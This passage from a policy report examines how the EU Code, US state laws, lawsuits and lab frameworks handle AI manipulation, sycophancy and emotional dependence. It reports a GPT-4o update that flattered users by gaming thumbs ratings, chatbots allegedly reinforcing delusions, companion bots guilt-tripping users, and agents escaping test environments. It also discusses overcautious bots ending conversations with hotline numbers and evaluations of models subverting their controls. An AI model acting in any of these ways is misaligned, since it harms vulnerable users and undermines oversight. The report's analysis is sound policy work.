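Measure 4.1, the rule about limits, requires companies to define "systemic risk tiers", which are measurable levels of danger based on what a model can do. The model must not yet have reached at least one of the tiers. Companies must use tiers for these four risks, but for other systemic risks they can use different criteria if tiers do not suit the risk.

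To define a tier above its current model, a company has to decide in advance what would be more dangerous than what it already has. Later models can reach even the highest tier. OpenAI's compliance framework, published in May 2026, defines its highest cyber tier in almost the same words as the Critical threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical by September, so it would need to add a fourth cyber tier to keep one that Astra has not reached.

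METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates a measurable tier for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. METR wrote the document as a template and does not claim that its tiers or safeguards are adequate.

A lab could write something similar for manipulation. It might set a tier at a model that can shift people who disagree with the position it argues for by 40 points on a 100-point scale, with at least half of the shift remaining a month later. That is more than the best methods in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments achieved, which moved such people by about 26 points. The number 40 is arbitrary, because nobody can show that severe harm begins there. But the shift would be measurable, and the lab would have to explain why it chose that number.

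The Code also normally requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for each systemic risk. After release, signatories must give some outside researchers free access to the models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against researchers who follow certain rules, and not to delay publication of those researchers' findings for more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases.

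The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is as long as the four weeks of weekday conversations in Kirk and colleagues' trial. A lab that wanted to test manipulation over several weeks could therefore hardly object that the Code expects faster results, although the lab would need more time to analyse the results.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three-tier tables for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says the risk tier may change substantially, but doesn't describe one.

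The company also says it estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. On a plain reading, the Code requires both an estimate and a tier for all four risks.

OpenAI may still be complying with the Code. The document is a public summary of a fuller framework, and the unredacted version that signatories must give the AI Office may describe a tier. If so, the public cannot see it, even though OpenAI published its tiers for hacking and weapons, where there is more reason for secrecy.

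OpenAI argues that many manipulation risks, such as covert influence operations, are best handled by monitoring after release. Monitoring does have an advantage: investigators can spot 500 fake accounts posting the same story, whereas a persuasion test before release cannot show who will misuse the model or whether anyone will listen to them. But the Code requires both monitoring and tests, and Google DeepMind's experiments show that a lab can measure at least part of the risk before release.

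OpenAI's definition of manipulation also has a narrower emphasis than the Code's. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The case of the deceived finance minister would fit none of these, though OpenAI does not present them as a complete list.

When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it listed risks from cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage, and loss of control, but not from manipulation. By July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation to its description of the framework.

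*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reproduces the framework's changelog, which gives a more precise date for the change. On 2 March 2026, Anthropic revised its tiers for "all four systemic risk categories" and introduced "nascent risk tiers for Harmful Manipulation". The wording suggests that manipulation may already have been a category without tiers. By the time Zhu collected the framework, Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts it, so readers can't easily check.

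The word "nascent" suggests that Anthropic, like OpenAI, regards the science as immature. Still, Anthropic added tiers within three months of publishing the framework. Its changelog lists no revisions to those tiers in June or July, when Anthropic updated its tiers for automated research.

### Who signed, and what Meta's refusal means

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the companies that signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (Reuters, 2025) reported it would. That chapter contains the rules on manipulation, so xAI has accepted them too. Meta is not listed as a signatory.

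| Lab | Signed the safety chapter? | Published treatment of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Names the risk but describes no tier |
| Anthropic | Yes | "Nascent" tiers since March 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | One critical capability level |
| xAI | Yes | No separate category in its August 2025 framework |
| Meta | No | No separate category in its April 2026 framework |

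Zhu describes a change at xAI that bears on the requirement for measurable tiers. In December 2025, xAI's published criterion for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. That standard was lax, but outsiders could check it. In June 2026, xAI replaced it with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk.

Meta refused to sign the Code. According to TechInformed, it said the Code was too restrictive and that Europe was heading "down the wrong path". Meta must still comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that do not sign must show compliance by other means. If Meta has a model covered by the systemic-risk rules, it must assess and reduce those risks, but it has not promised to treat manipulation as one of them or to write tiers for it.

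Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, so developers that decline to sign may be at a disadvantage.

The Commission gained the power to fine companies under these rules on 2 August 2026. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Those investigations would concern containment and cybersecurity, so they would be unlikely to settle whether OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is good enough.

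### Could the Code reach emotional dependence?

The Code requires signatories to look beyond the four named risks, and its examples of other areas include public mental health, economic security, democratic processes and non-discrimination. Emotional dependence could therefore fall under mental health, and job loss under economic security. Other labs have widened their voluntary frameworks in similar ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a minority of frameworks cover risks such as large-scale unlawful discrimination and child sexual exploitation.

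But a harm on the list counts as a systemic risk only if it meets three conditions. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on things like public health. And that impact must be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that use the model.

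ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so a significant impact is plausible. The impact could also spread if a company built a companion app on a model that encourages attachment, since the app might encourage it too.

The main obstacle is the requirement that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities. People became attached to Replika when chatbots were far less capable, and Kirk and colleagues produced attachment with Llama 3.1, which was not among the most advanced models when they published. A lab could reasonably conclude that dependence comes from warmth and availability, which don't require a frontier model. A regulator could reply that a model with a realistic voice and a memory of every conversation creates a stronger kind of attachment. The evidence so far doesn't show which view is right.

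Emotional dependence is more likely to be covered by the Code than by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI requires a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, and slow dependence is neither. Under the Code, speed and difficulty of reversal can strengthen the case for covering a harm, but they aren't required. The Code also counts the number of users as a possible source of risk.

If a lab did decide that dependence was a systemic risk, Measure 4.1 would give it more freedom than it has with manipulation, because the lab could use criteria other than capability tiers, which are poorly suited to a trait like warmth. For instance, it could agree not to release a model if volunteers who used it for four weeks became significantly more dependent than those who used its predecessor.

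The lab decides, at least initially, whether a risk qualifies. In its report to the AI Office, it must explain how it identified risks, so officials could ask why it left out mental health. The public may see only a summary of the report. METR's template goes further by having the company use its model cards to publish its reasons for including or excluding each risk.

The narrow list of four risks was partly a compromise. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes tension during the drafting over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to others, such as threats to fundamental rights. These other dangers might be more likely to affect vulnerable people now, but giving them equal weight would make companies' costs harder to predict. The final list barely mentions fundamental rights except under manipulation.

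### When one death is enough

The Code's incident-reporting rules have a much lower threshold. If a signatory suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused someone's death, it must report this within 10 days of learning that its model was involved. For serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, it has 15 days. It must then update the authorities at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

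A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot could therefore lead to a report, although one death is far below the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The word "likelihood" makes the rule hard to apply. A company that receives a complaint from the person's family may sincerely believe that illness caused the death, and nobody outside the company may know that it considered the question. The reports go to officials, not the public, and under the Code, filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

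The AI Act also bans some manipulation, regardless of how capable the model is. Since February 2025, companies have not been allowed to sell or use an AI system whose manipulative or deceptive techniques seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

The ban might apply to the companion persona that sulks when users mention their friends. Making users feel guilty is a manipulative technique, and a user who cancels plans out of guilt has made a decision they might not otherwise have made. One missed dinner would not be a significant harm, but a year of isolation that ended in severe depression might be. Ordinary warmth would usually fall outside the ban because kindness is not a manipulative technique.

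Akbulut and colleagues point out that European rules define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They argue that evaluations should also look at the process, because manipulation disrespects a person's ability to decide for themselves even when nothing bad follows. This is a good reason to test for manipulative tactics before release, when there are no outcomes yet. Making those tactics a punishable offence is harder, because almost every advertisement plays on people's feelings to some extent.

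### Why American frontier laws mostly miss these harms

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a model will "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

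- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's threshold of 50 people is much lower than OpenAI's "thousands", but the harm must come from a "single incident", which excludes most of the harms that chatbots cause gradually. Suppose ChatGPT contributed to the deaths of one in 20,000 of the roughly 1.2 million weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Those 60 deaths would normally count as separate incidents under SB 53, and none would involve a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from human control.

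The rule on theft can cover manipulation because it includes theft by false pretences. A model that ran an investment fraud without human oversight and took more than $1 billion from its victims could qualify, if a court treated the whole scheme as one incident. A political campaign that used a model to mislead millions of voters would not qualify.

OpenAI uses much of the California wording in its compliance framework. Its definition of systemic risk includes risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. The same document also covers harmful manipulation under EU rules, which fits awkwardly with this definition because a distorted election may cause no deaths or property damage. Because the definition uses the word "including", smaller or more scattered harms could still count, but OpenAI does not explain when.

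SB 53 also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty if they do not. The law could therefore reach some harms outside its own definition of catastrophe. For example, if a lab put a clear test for emotional dependence into its SB 53 framework and then skipped it, the attorney general might have a case. But if a lab promises only to explore a risk, there is very little to enforce. The law could also discourage labs from making precise promises about harms they do not have to cover.

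New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The version the legislature first passed set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law close to California's, including in its focus on catastrophic risk.

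Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year, which no other state requires. An auditor could find that a lab had not run a test it promised, but the audit would not add a test for dependence if the lab's framework lacked one.

Anthropic supports this narrow approach. It endorsed SB 53 and has proposed further rules for risks that are severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term (Anthropic, 2026). The proposal would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. Anthropic expects the list of risks to change as people learn more about frontier models.

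The case for narrow laws is much the same as the case for narrow frameworks, that a company can plan for a short list of disasters and an official can check whether it did. But laws have an advantage over voluntary policies because a legislature can pass separate laws for other harms. California did this when it passed a chatbot law in the same autumn as SB 53.

### Laws for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. It excludes bots that only do things like customer service or productivity work. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, OpenAI would have a hard time arguing that ChatGPT falls outside it, even though ChatGPT can do far more than provide company.

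A company must tell users that they are talking to AI if they might reasonably think otherwise. It must also have a procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is under 18, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for these users.

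Common Sense Media's testers used ChatGPT for three hours across different chats without seeing a break reminder. This alone does not prove a violation, because the law concerns "continuing" interactions and a company might argue that the time restarts with each new chat.

The three-hour interval also limits what the rule can do. OpenAI says very few teenagers talk to ChatGPT for that long without stopping, so a company that did only the legal minimum would never show a reminder to most teenage users. The others would see one only after three hours with the chatbot.

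Another weakness is that the law's stronger protections for minors depend on whether the company knows that a user is a minor. If ChatGPT wrongly classifies a 15-year-old as an adult, OpenAI may be able to say that it did not know the user's age. This rule makes the law easier to follow for a company that can't see its users, but it also gives the company little reason to investigate ambiguous cases.

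From July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. This will make data public that OpenAI does not currently publish in this form. The count will not include people who needed a referral and did not get one. ChatGPT also tends to offer crisis resources in response to ordinary questions about ADHD, which would raise the count.

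SB 243 does little about dependence itself. An earlier draft would have restricted the unpredictable rewards that some apps use to keep people coming back, but legislators removed that part. A chatbot could still encourage dependence by telling users how much it missed them, even if it reminded them every three hours that it is not human.

Another California bill, AB 1064, came closer to a release gate for dependence and sycophancy. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, or put agreeing with a child ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, arguing that its broad restrictions might unintentionally ban children from using these products altogether.

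The objection has force because almost any chatbot could foreseeably agree with a child about something false, so a strict reading would leave few products on the market. A law could instead require companies to keep the rate of such replies below a set level on an independent test. But no agreed test exists, as the differences between OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Common Sense Media's results show.

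New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also remind users of all ages, at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a person. The law covers systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A dedicated companion app would usually fit this definition, but it is less clear whether a general assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT does.

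Some states have regulated a narrower use of AI. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, though licensed professionals may use it for support tasks. The law stops companies from selling an AI therapist in Illinois, but it helps much less when someone discusses their divorce with a general chatbot.

### Inquiries by regulators

The Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies to provide information: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Anthropic was not among them. The commission asked how the companies make money from engagement, test for harm before and after release, and enforce their age limits.

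The commission issued these orders under its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies must answer, so the commission may get evidence that no outside researcher could, such as internal tests left out of a system card. To force a company to change its product, the commission would have to bring a case for unfair or deceptive practices, or negotiate a settlement.

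Deception may be easier to prove than dependence. If a company told parents that it would alert them when their child was in danger, and knew that the alerts often failed, the commission could compare the promise with how the alerts worked, without having to show that the chatbot harmed anyone's friendships.

State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer laws. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test models for such outputs before release and to allow independent audits. The letter created no new obligations, but in it the attorneys general warned that they might treat a chatbot that reinforces a user's delusions as a dangerous product.

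In 2025, Italy's regulator fined the company behind the companion chatbot Replika €5 million under data protection law, finding that it had no proper legal basis for processing users' data and no effective way to check their ages. The case was about personal data rather than attachment, so the regulator didn't have to prove what months of conversation had done to users.

### Lawsuits over deaths and delusions

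Injury law can apply to a single death. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. The companies argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue, including claims that treated the app as a defective product. The judge declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. A settlement compensates the family but leaves no final ruling for other courts to follow.

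The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing his death. In a November court filing, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its rules by bypassing its safeguards.

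Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. Four involved people who had killed themselves, and three involved people who said ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions or other psychological crises. A month later, the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's paranoid beliefs about her before he killed her and himself. In March 2026, a father sued Google over his adult son's death, alleging that Gemini had reinforced his son's delusion.

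These are allegations, and the lawyers who brought them chose cases with shocking transcripts. Even so, a court can address causation without estimating how many suicides chatbots cause among hundreds of millions of people, which researchers have been unable to do. It only has to decide whether a defect or a careless decision probably contributed to one person's death, and it can read every message that person sent.

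That question can still be hard to answer. Someone may have been depressed for years, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and turned to it for comfort only in the last few weeks of their life. Some of its replies might have delayed their death and others hastened it. A jury will also know that the person died, which may make the warning signs look more obvious than they were.

The threat of damages can lead companies to change products before any court reaches a verdict. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raine family sued, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in November 2025, while it faced several suits. Regulators and the press were also pressing both companies, so it is hard to say how much the suits contributed.

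Liability could also make chatbots worse for some people. A company that fears being sued may train its model to recite a hotline number and end the conversation whenever someone mentions despair. Claude's constitution raises concerns about this kind of self-protection. A person who wanted to talk through a bad evening might then get less help, even if the company faced less risk of a lawsuit.

Lawsuits could also make companies less willing to publish bad scores in system cards. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, and released it anyway. A lawyer could use that score to argue that the company knew about a danger. Leaving a bad score out of a system card offers only limited protection, because courts can order a company to hand over internal results. But a company could avoid having a score to hand over by not running the test, unless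 a law required it to.

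## Have the labs kept their promises about these harms?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy at the time. It then explained in unusual detail what had gone wrong and promised to change how it approves new models. Outsiders rarely get both an explanation and a commitment for a harm outside the catastrophic-risk frameworks.

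### How the GPT-4o update got through

The update reached users on 24 and 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

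OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. The company promised to steer training away from sycophancy and to build more guardrails for honesty. Its longer account of 2 May is more revealing because it describes the tests and the decision to release.

The problem began in reinforcement learning, where OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings often catch mistakes, but they can also favour agreement. A man who says he wants to quit his job tonight may prefer a reply that calls him brave to one that asks about his savings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and others, including some to the model's memory, had each looked like an improvement alone but together weakened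 the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

The update then did generally well in OpenAI's automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in a live trial seemed to like it. Some of the experts who chat with each new model before launch worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but had not made it an explicit part of this hands-on testing. Staff were also researching emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

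A few experienced people felt uneasy about an OpenAI model that had good results. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial had liked it, and a week later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The trial could hardly have revealed the problem. In such trials, OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, which of two replies people prefer, and how they use ChatGPT. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups should do well in a trial that counts them. The expert testers had a better chance of noticing the problem, since their job was to judge whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended.

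Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its written rules for model behaviour, has an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. He found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted it to have.

The Preparedness Framework did not help either. OpenAI had published the new version nine days before the rollout began, but applies it to incremental updates only if they bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, and agreeing with people does not make a model more capable. Fortune reported that Adler had criticised that version for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, though he was happy overall to see an update. OpenAI's other tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. The company also tested for deception and hallucination, but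 used those tests more to track progress than to block releases.

### What OpenAI promised next

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds to block a launch, even when user trials look good and the evidence is indirect or comes from testers' impressions;
- add sycophancy tests to the launch process;
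- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model early and send feedback;
- announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations.

The promise to block launches reverses the reasoning from April. It is also the hardest promise to verify, because the public rarely learns which models a company held back, or why.

### What became of the promises

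The table lists some of the labs' public promises and stated practices on societal harms. "Cannot be checked" means the evidence needed to settle the matter is not public.

| Date | Promise or stated practice | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI: handle persuasion through the Model Spec, usage rules and investigations, and keep studying it | The rules and investigations continued; in May 2026 OpenAI was still working out how to assess manipulation | Partly kept |
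| May 2025 | OpenAI: test for sycophancy before launch | The GPT-5 card reported progress; the cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 have no section on it | Partly kept in public |
| May 2025 | OpenAI: let behaviour problems block a launch | OpenAI released three models with lower emotional-reliance scores than their predecessors | Cannot be checked |
| May 2025 | OpenAI: explain updates and their limitations | The GPT-5.1 card admitted lower scores; OpenAI did not explain the sharp fall in GPT-5.5's | Partly kept |
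| 2025 | Anthropic: learn what extreme emotional use looks like | Sharma and colleagues recorded attachment and reliance, but did not follow users over time | Partly kept |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind: test models against a manipulation threshold | It assessed Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon | Kept |
| October 2025 | OpenAI: add emotional reliance and mental health to its standard tests for future models | Results appeared in cards from November 2025 to September 2026 | Kept in those cards |
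| November 2025 | Meta: train its AI to direct teenagers in crisis to expert help | Common Sense Media found regular failures, but Meta said the tests came before important updates | Cannot be checked |
| December 2025 | xAI: deploy models only if they are dishonest less than 50% of the time on the MASK test | xAI replaced this with a general statement in June 2026 | Dropped |
| By January 2026 | OpenAI: consult expert advisers on well-being | The advisers opposed erotica in ChatGPT; OpenAI said it would go ahead, then postponed it | Kept, but the advisers have no veto |
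| June 2026 | Anthropic: commit $200 million to research on AI and jobs | The fund is about six months old | Too early to judge |
| July 2026 | OpenAI: remind teenagers more often to take breaks | Testers saw two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in very long chats | Partly kept at best |

OpenAI may still test every model for sycophancy and leave the results out of its system cards. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) states, "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it." Without those results, the public cannot tell whether OpenAI has made progress on sycophancy in its 2026 models.

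The emotional-reliance tests are a better example of follow-through. OpenAI introduced them in October 2025 and kept reporting the results even when they were embarrassing. It never promised a minimum score, so it could release a model that scored worse without breaking its promise.

The launch-blocking promise is harder to judge. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant despite its lower emotional-reliance score, but that does not prove it broke the promise. It had agreed only to consider such problems as possible reasons to stop a launch, and it did not name emotional reliance among its examples. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, a live trial again looked more reassuring than other evidence, but the company handled this better than it had in April 2025. It counted undesirable replies in the trial instead of relying on whether people liked the model, and it disclosed that the results conflicted.

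OpenAI could settle the question by describing one launch that it delayed or changed because of a behaviour problem. It published a detailed account of how it slowed work on Astra because of cyber risks, so it can evidently describe such a decision without revealing much that would help a rival.

The advisory board on well-being shows how little a kept promise can guarantee, since OpenAI consulted its members but did not need their consent.

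xAI's promise was the only one in the table with a score that a model had to meet before release, and the company dropped it. Labs have been more willing to run tests and publish results than to say in advance which result would stop them.

### Who makes sure a lab follows through

For catastrophic risks, OpenAI assigns duties to particular groups. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations about releases, approves the threat models, and decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. The group's decisions and reasoning must be documented, and employees can ask for a summary.

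The group also reviews research on abilities in the Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but does not yet track, and can recommend changes to the framework. Persuasion and emotional dependence are not on that list, so the framework also would not require the group to consider new trials showing that a chatbot made people much more isolated.

The table compares these duties, and Anthropic's, with what the two companies have said about other harms.

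| | Catastrophic risks | Harms such as dependence and sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: approval before launch | Safety Advisory Group, then leadership | A behaviour review, but OpenAI did not say who gives approval |
| OpenAI: board oversight | Safety and Security Committee | No role under the Preparedness Framework |
| OpenAI: outside input | Independent evaluators, if OpenAI thinks a model warrants them and they are available | Clinicians and well-being advisers |
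| Anthropic: regular reporting | A Risk Report every three to six months | Research papers with no set schedule |
| Anthropic: outside review | External reviewers of Risk Reports | No equivalent under the scaling policy |
| Anthropic: staff concerns | An anonymous channel for breaches of the policy | A general forum, and an emergency system for harmful misuse |

Google DeepMind's framework provides for formal review of manipulation, but not of emotional dependence without a manipulator.

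Giving a committee formal duties does not guarantee its independence. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular report card on AI companies, the Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI's leadership lose its power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The institute also says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without top executives' agreement. But when a company names a committee, outsiders at least know whom to ask about a bad decision.

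There is also some doubt about who does this work at OpenAI. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites an August 2026 Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, which are the three tracked categories, all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The spokesperson listed no leader for mental health, which Altman had mentioned when he advertised for a Head of Preparedness seven months earlier. This does not mean that nobody is responsible for it, because other teams at OpenAI work on mental health.

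### What the embedded assessors will examine

Outside assessors could check a lab's promises directly if they could see its internal tests and talk to its staff. In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to how they train, test and deploy models, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic pledged this first, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed on 12 September. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles to guide assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026).

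OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The organisations' work concerns model alignment, safeguards and the systems that monitor models.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest team with a published headcount. Six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors in training, tests and internal use. They will also examine whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice such attempts.

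METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings.

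The work of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, comes closest to covering the harms that the frameworks leave out. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted).

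Sycophancy can be a form of reward hacking. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting the quirks of the people who evaluate them, so that their answers look better without being better. The GPT-4o update fits this description, since it was trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Transluce could therefore examine sycophancy if the tests OpenAI shares include it. Transluce's review of manipulation could also be relevant to a chatbot that makes users feel guilty for leaving.

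But none of the four organisations has announced an assessment of emotional dependence, the reinforcement of delusions or job loss. OpenAI reports its tests for emotional reliance and mental health as baseline safety evaluations, so a review of its alignment tests may not include them. OpenAI also promised in May 2025 to block launches over behaviour problems, but it has not asked anyone to check whether it does.

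The terms of access would make that promise hard to check anyway. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In the GPT-4o case, the best warning was some testers' feeling that the model was slightly off. An assessor who saw only the test results would have concluded that the launch was fine.

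OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Some limits are reasonable, since a company has to protect trade secrets and its staff's privacy, and researchers looking for sabotage by a model may not need everyone's messages. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody forced it to, but thinks the programme falls well short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

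OpenAI's agreement with Transluce includes some useful protections. OpenAI can turn down requests for access and ask for redactions, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce accepts computing power, equipment and workspace from OpenAI, but no other compensation. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report. OpenAI could apply the same terms to an outside assessment of emotional reliance. The assessor would mainly need the test conversations, the results of live trials and the record of launch decisions.

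### How the AI Safety Index grades current harms

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts reviewed the evidence available up to 3 June and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they know best. The table shows five labs' overall grades and their grades in the two most relevant areas.

| Lab | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Overall |
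|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D− | C− | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | F |

Meta and xAI did worse on current harms than on their frameworks, which shows again that a company's policy for catastrophes is a poor guide to how it handles everyday problems. The Current Harms grade is also not a good measure of the harms chatbots do to their users. Four of its nine indicators are standard safety benchmarks. The other five cover watermarks on AI-generated content, privacy, military work, protection against customers who retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and how companies respond to serious incidents.

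The indicator for incidents can include deaths that families blame on chatbots, and one set of benchmarks tests whether models stay honest under pressure, but no indicator directly measures emotional dependence. A company whose chatbot tells lonely users how much it missed them could still raise its grade by improving its image watermarks.

The Future of Life Institute quotes one of its reviewers, who called the grade "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". It says its results probably understate the true harm because AI-associated psychosis, self-harm and the loss of independent thinking are hard to measure or compare. It plans to cover more of these problems in future editions.

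The grading method has other weaknesses. The institute relies mainly on what companies publish and cannot verify their claims, so an open company may look worse than a secretive one with the same problem, or look better just for being open. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. Individual grades are confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer gave a C or that some gave a B and others a D.

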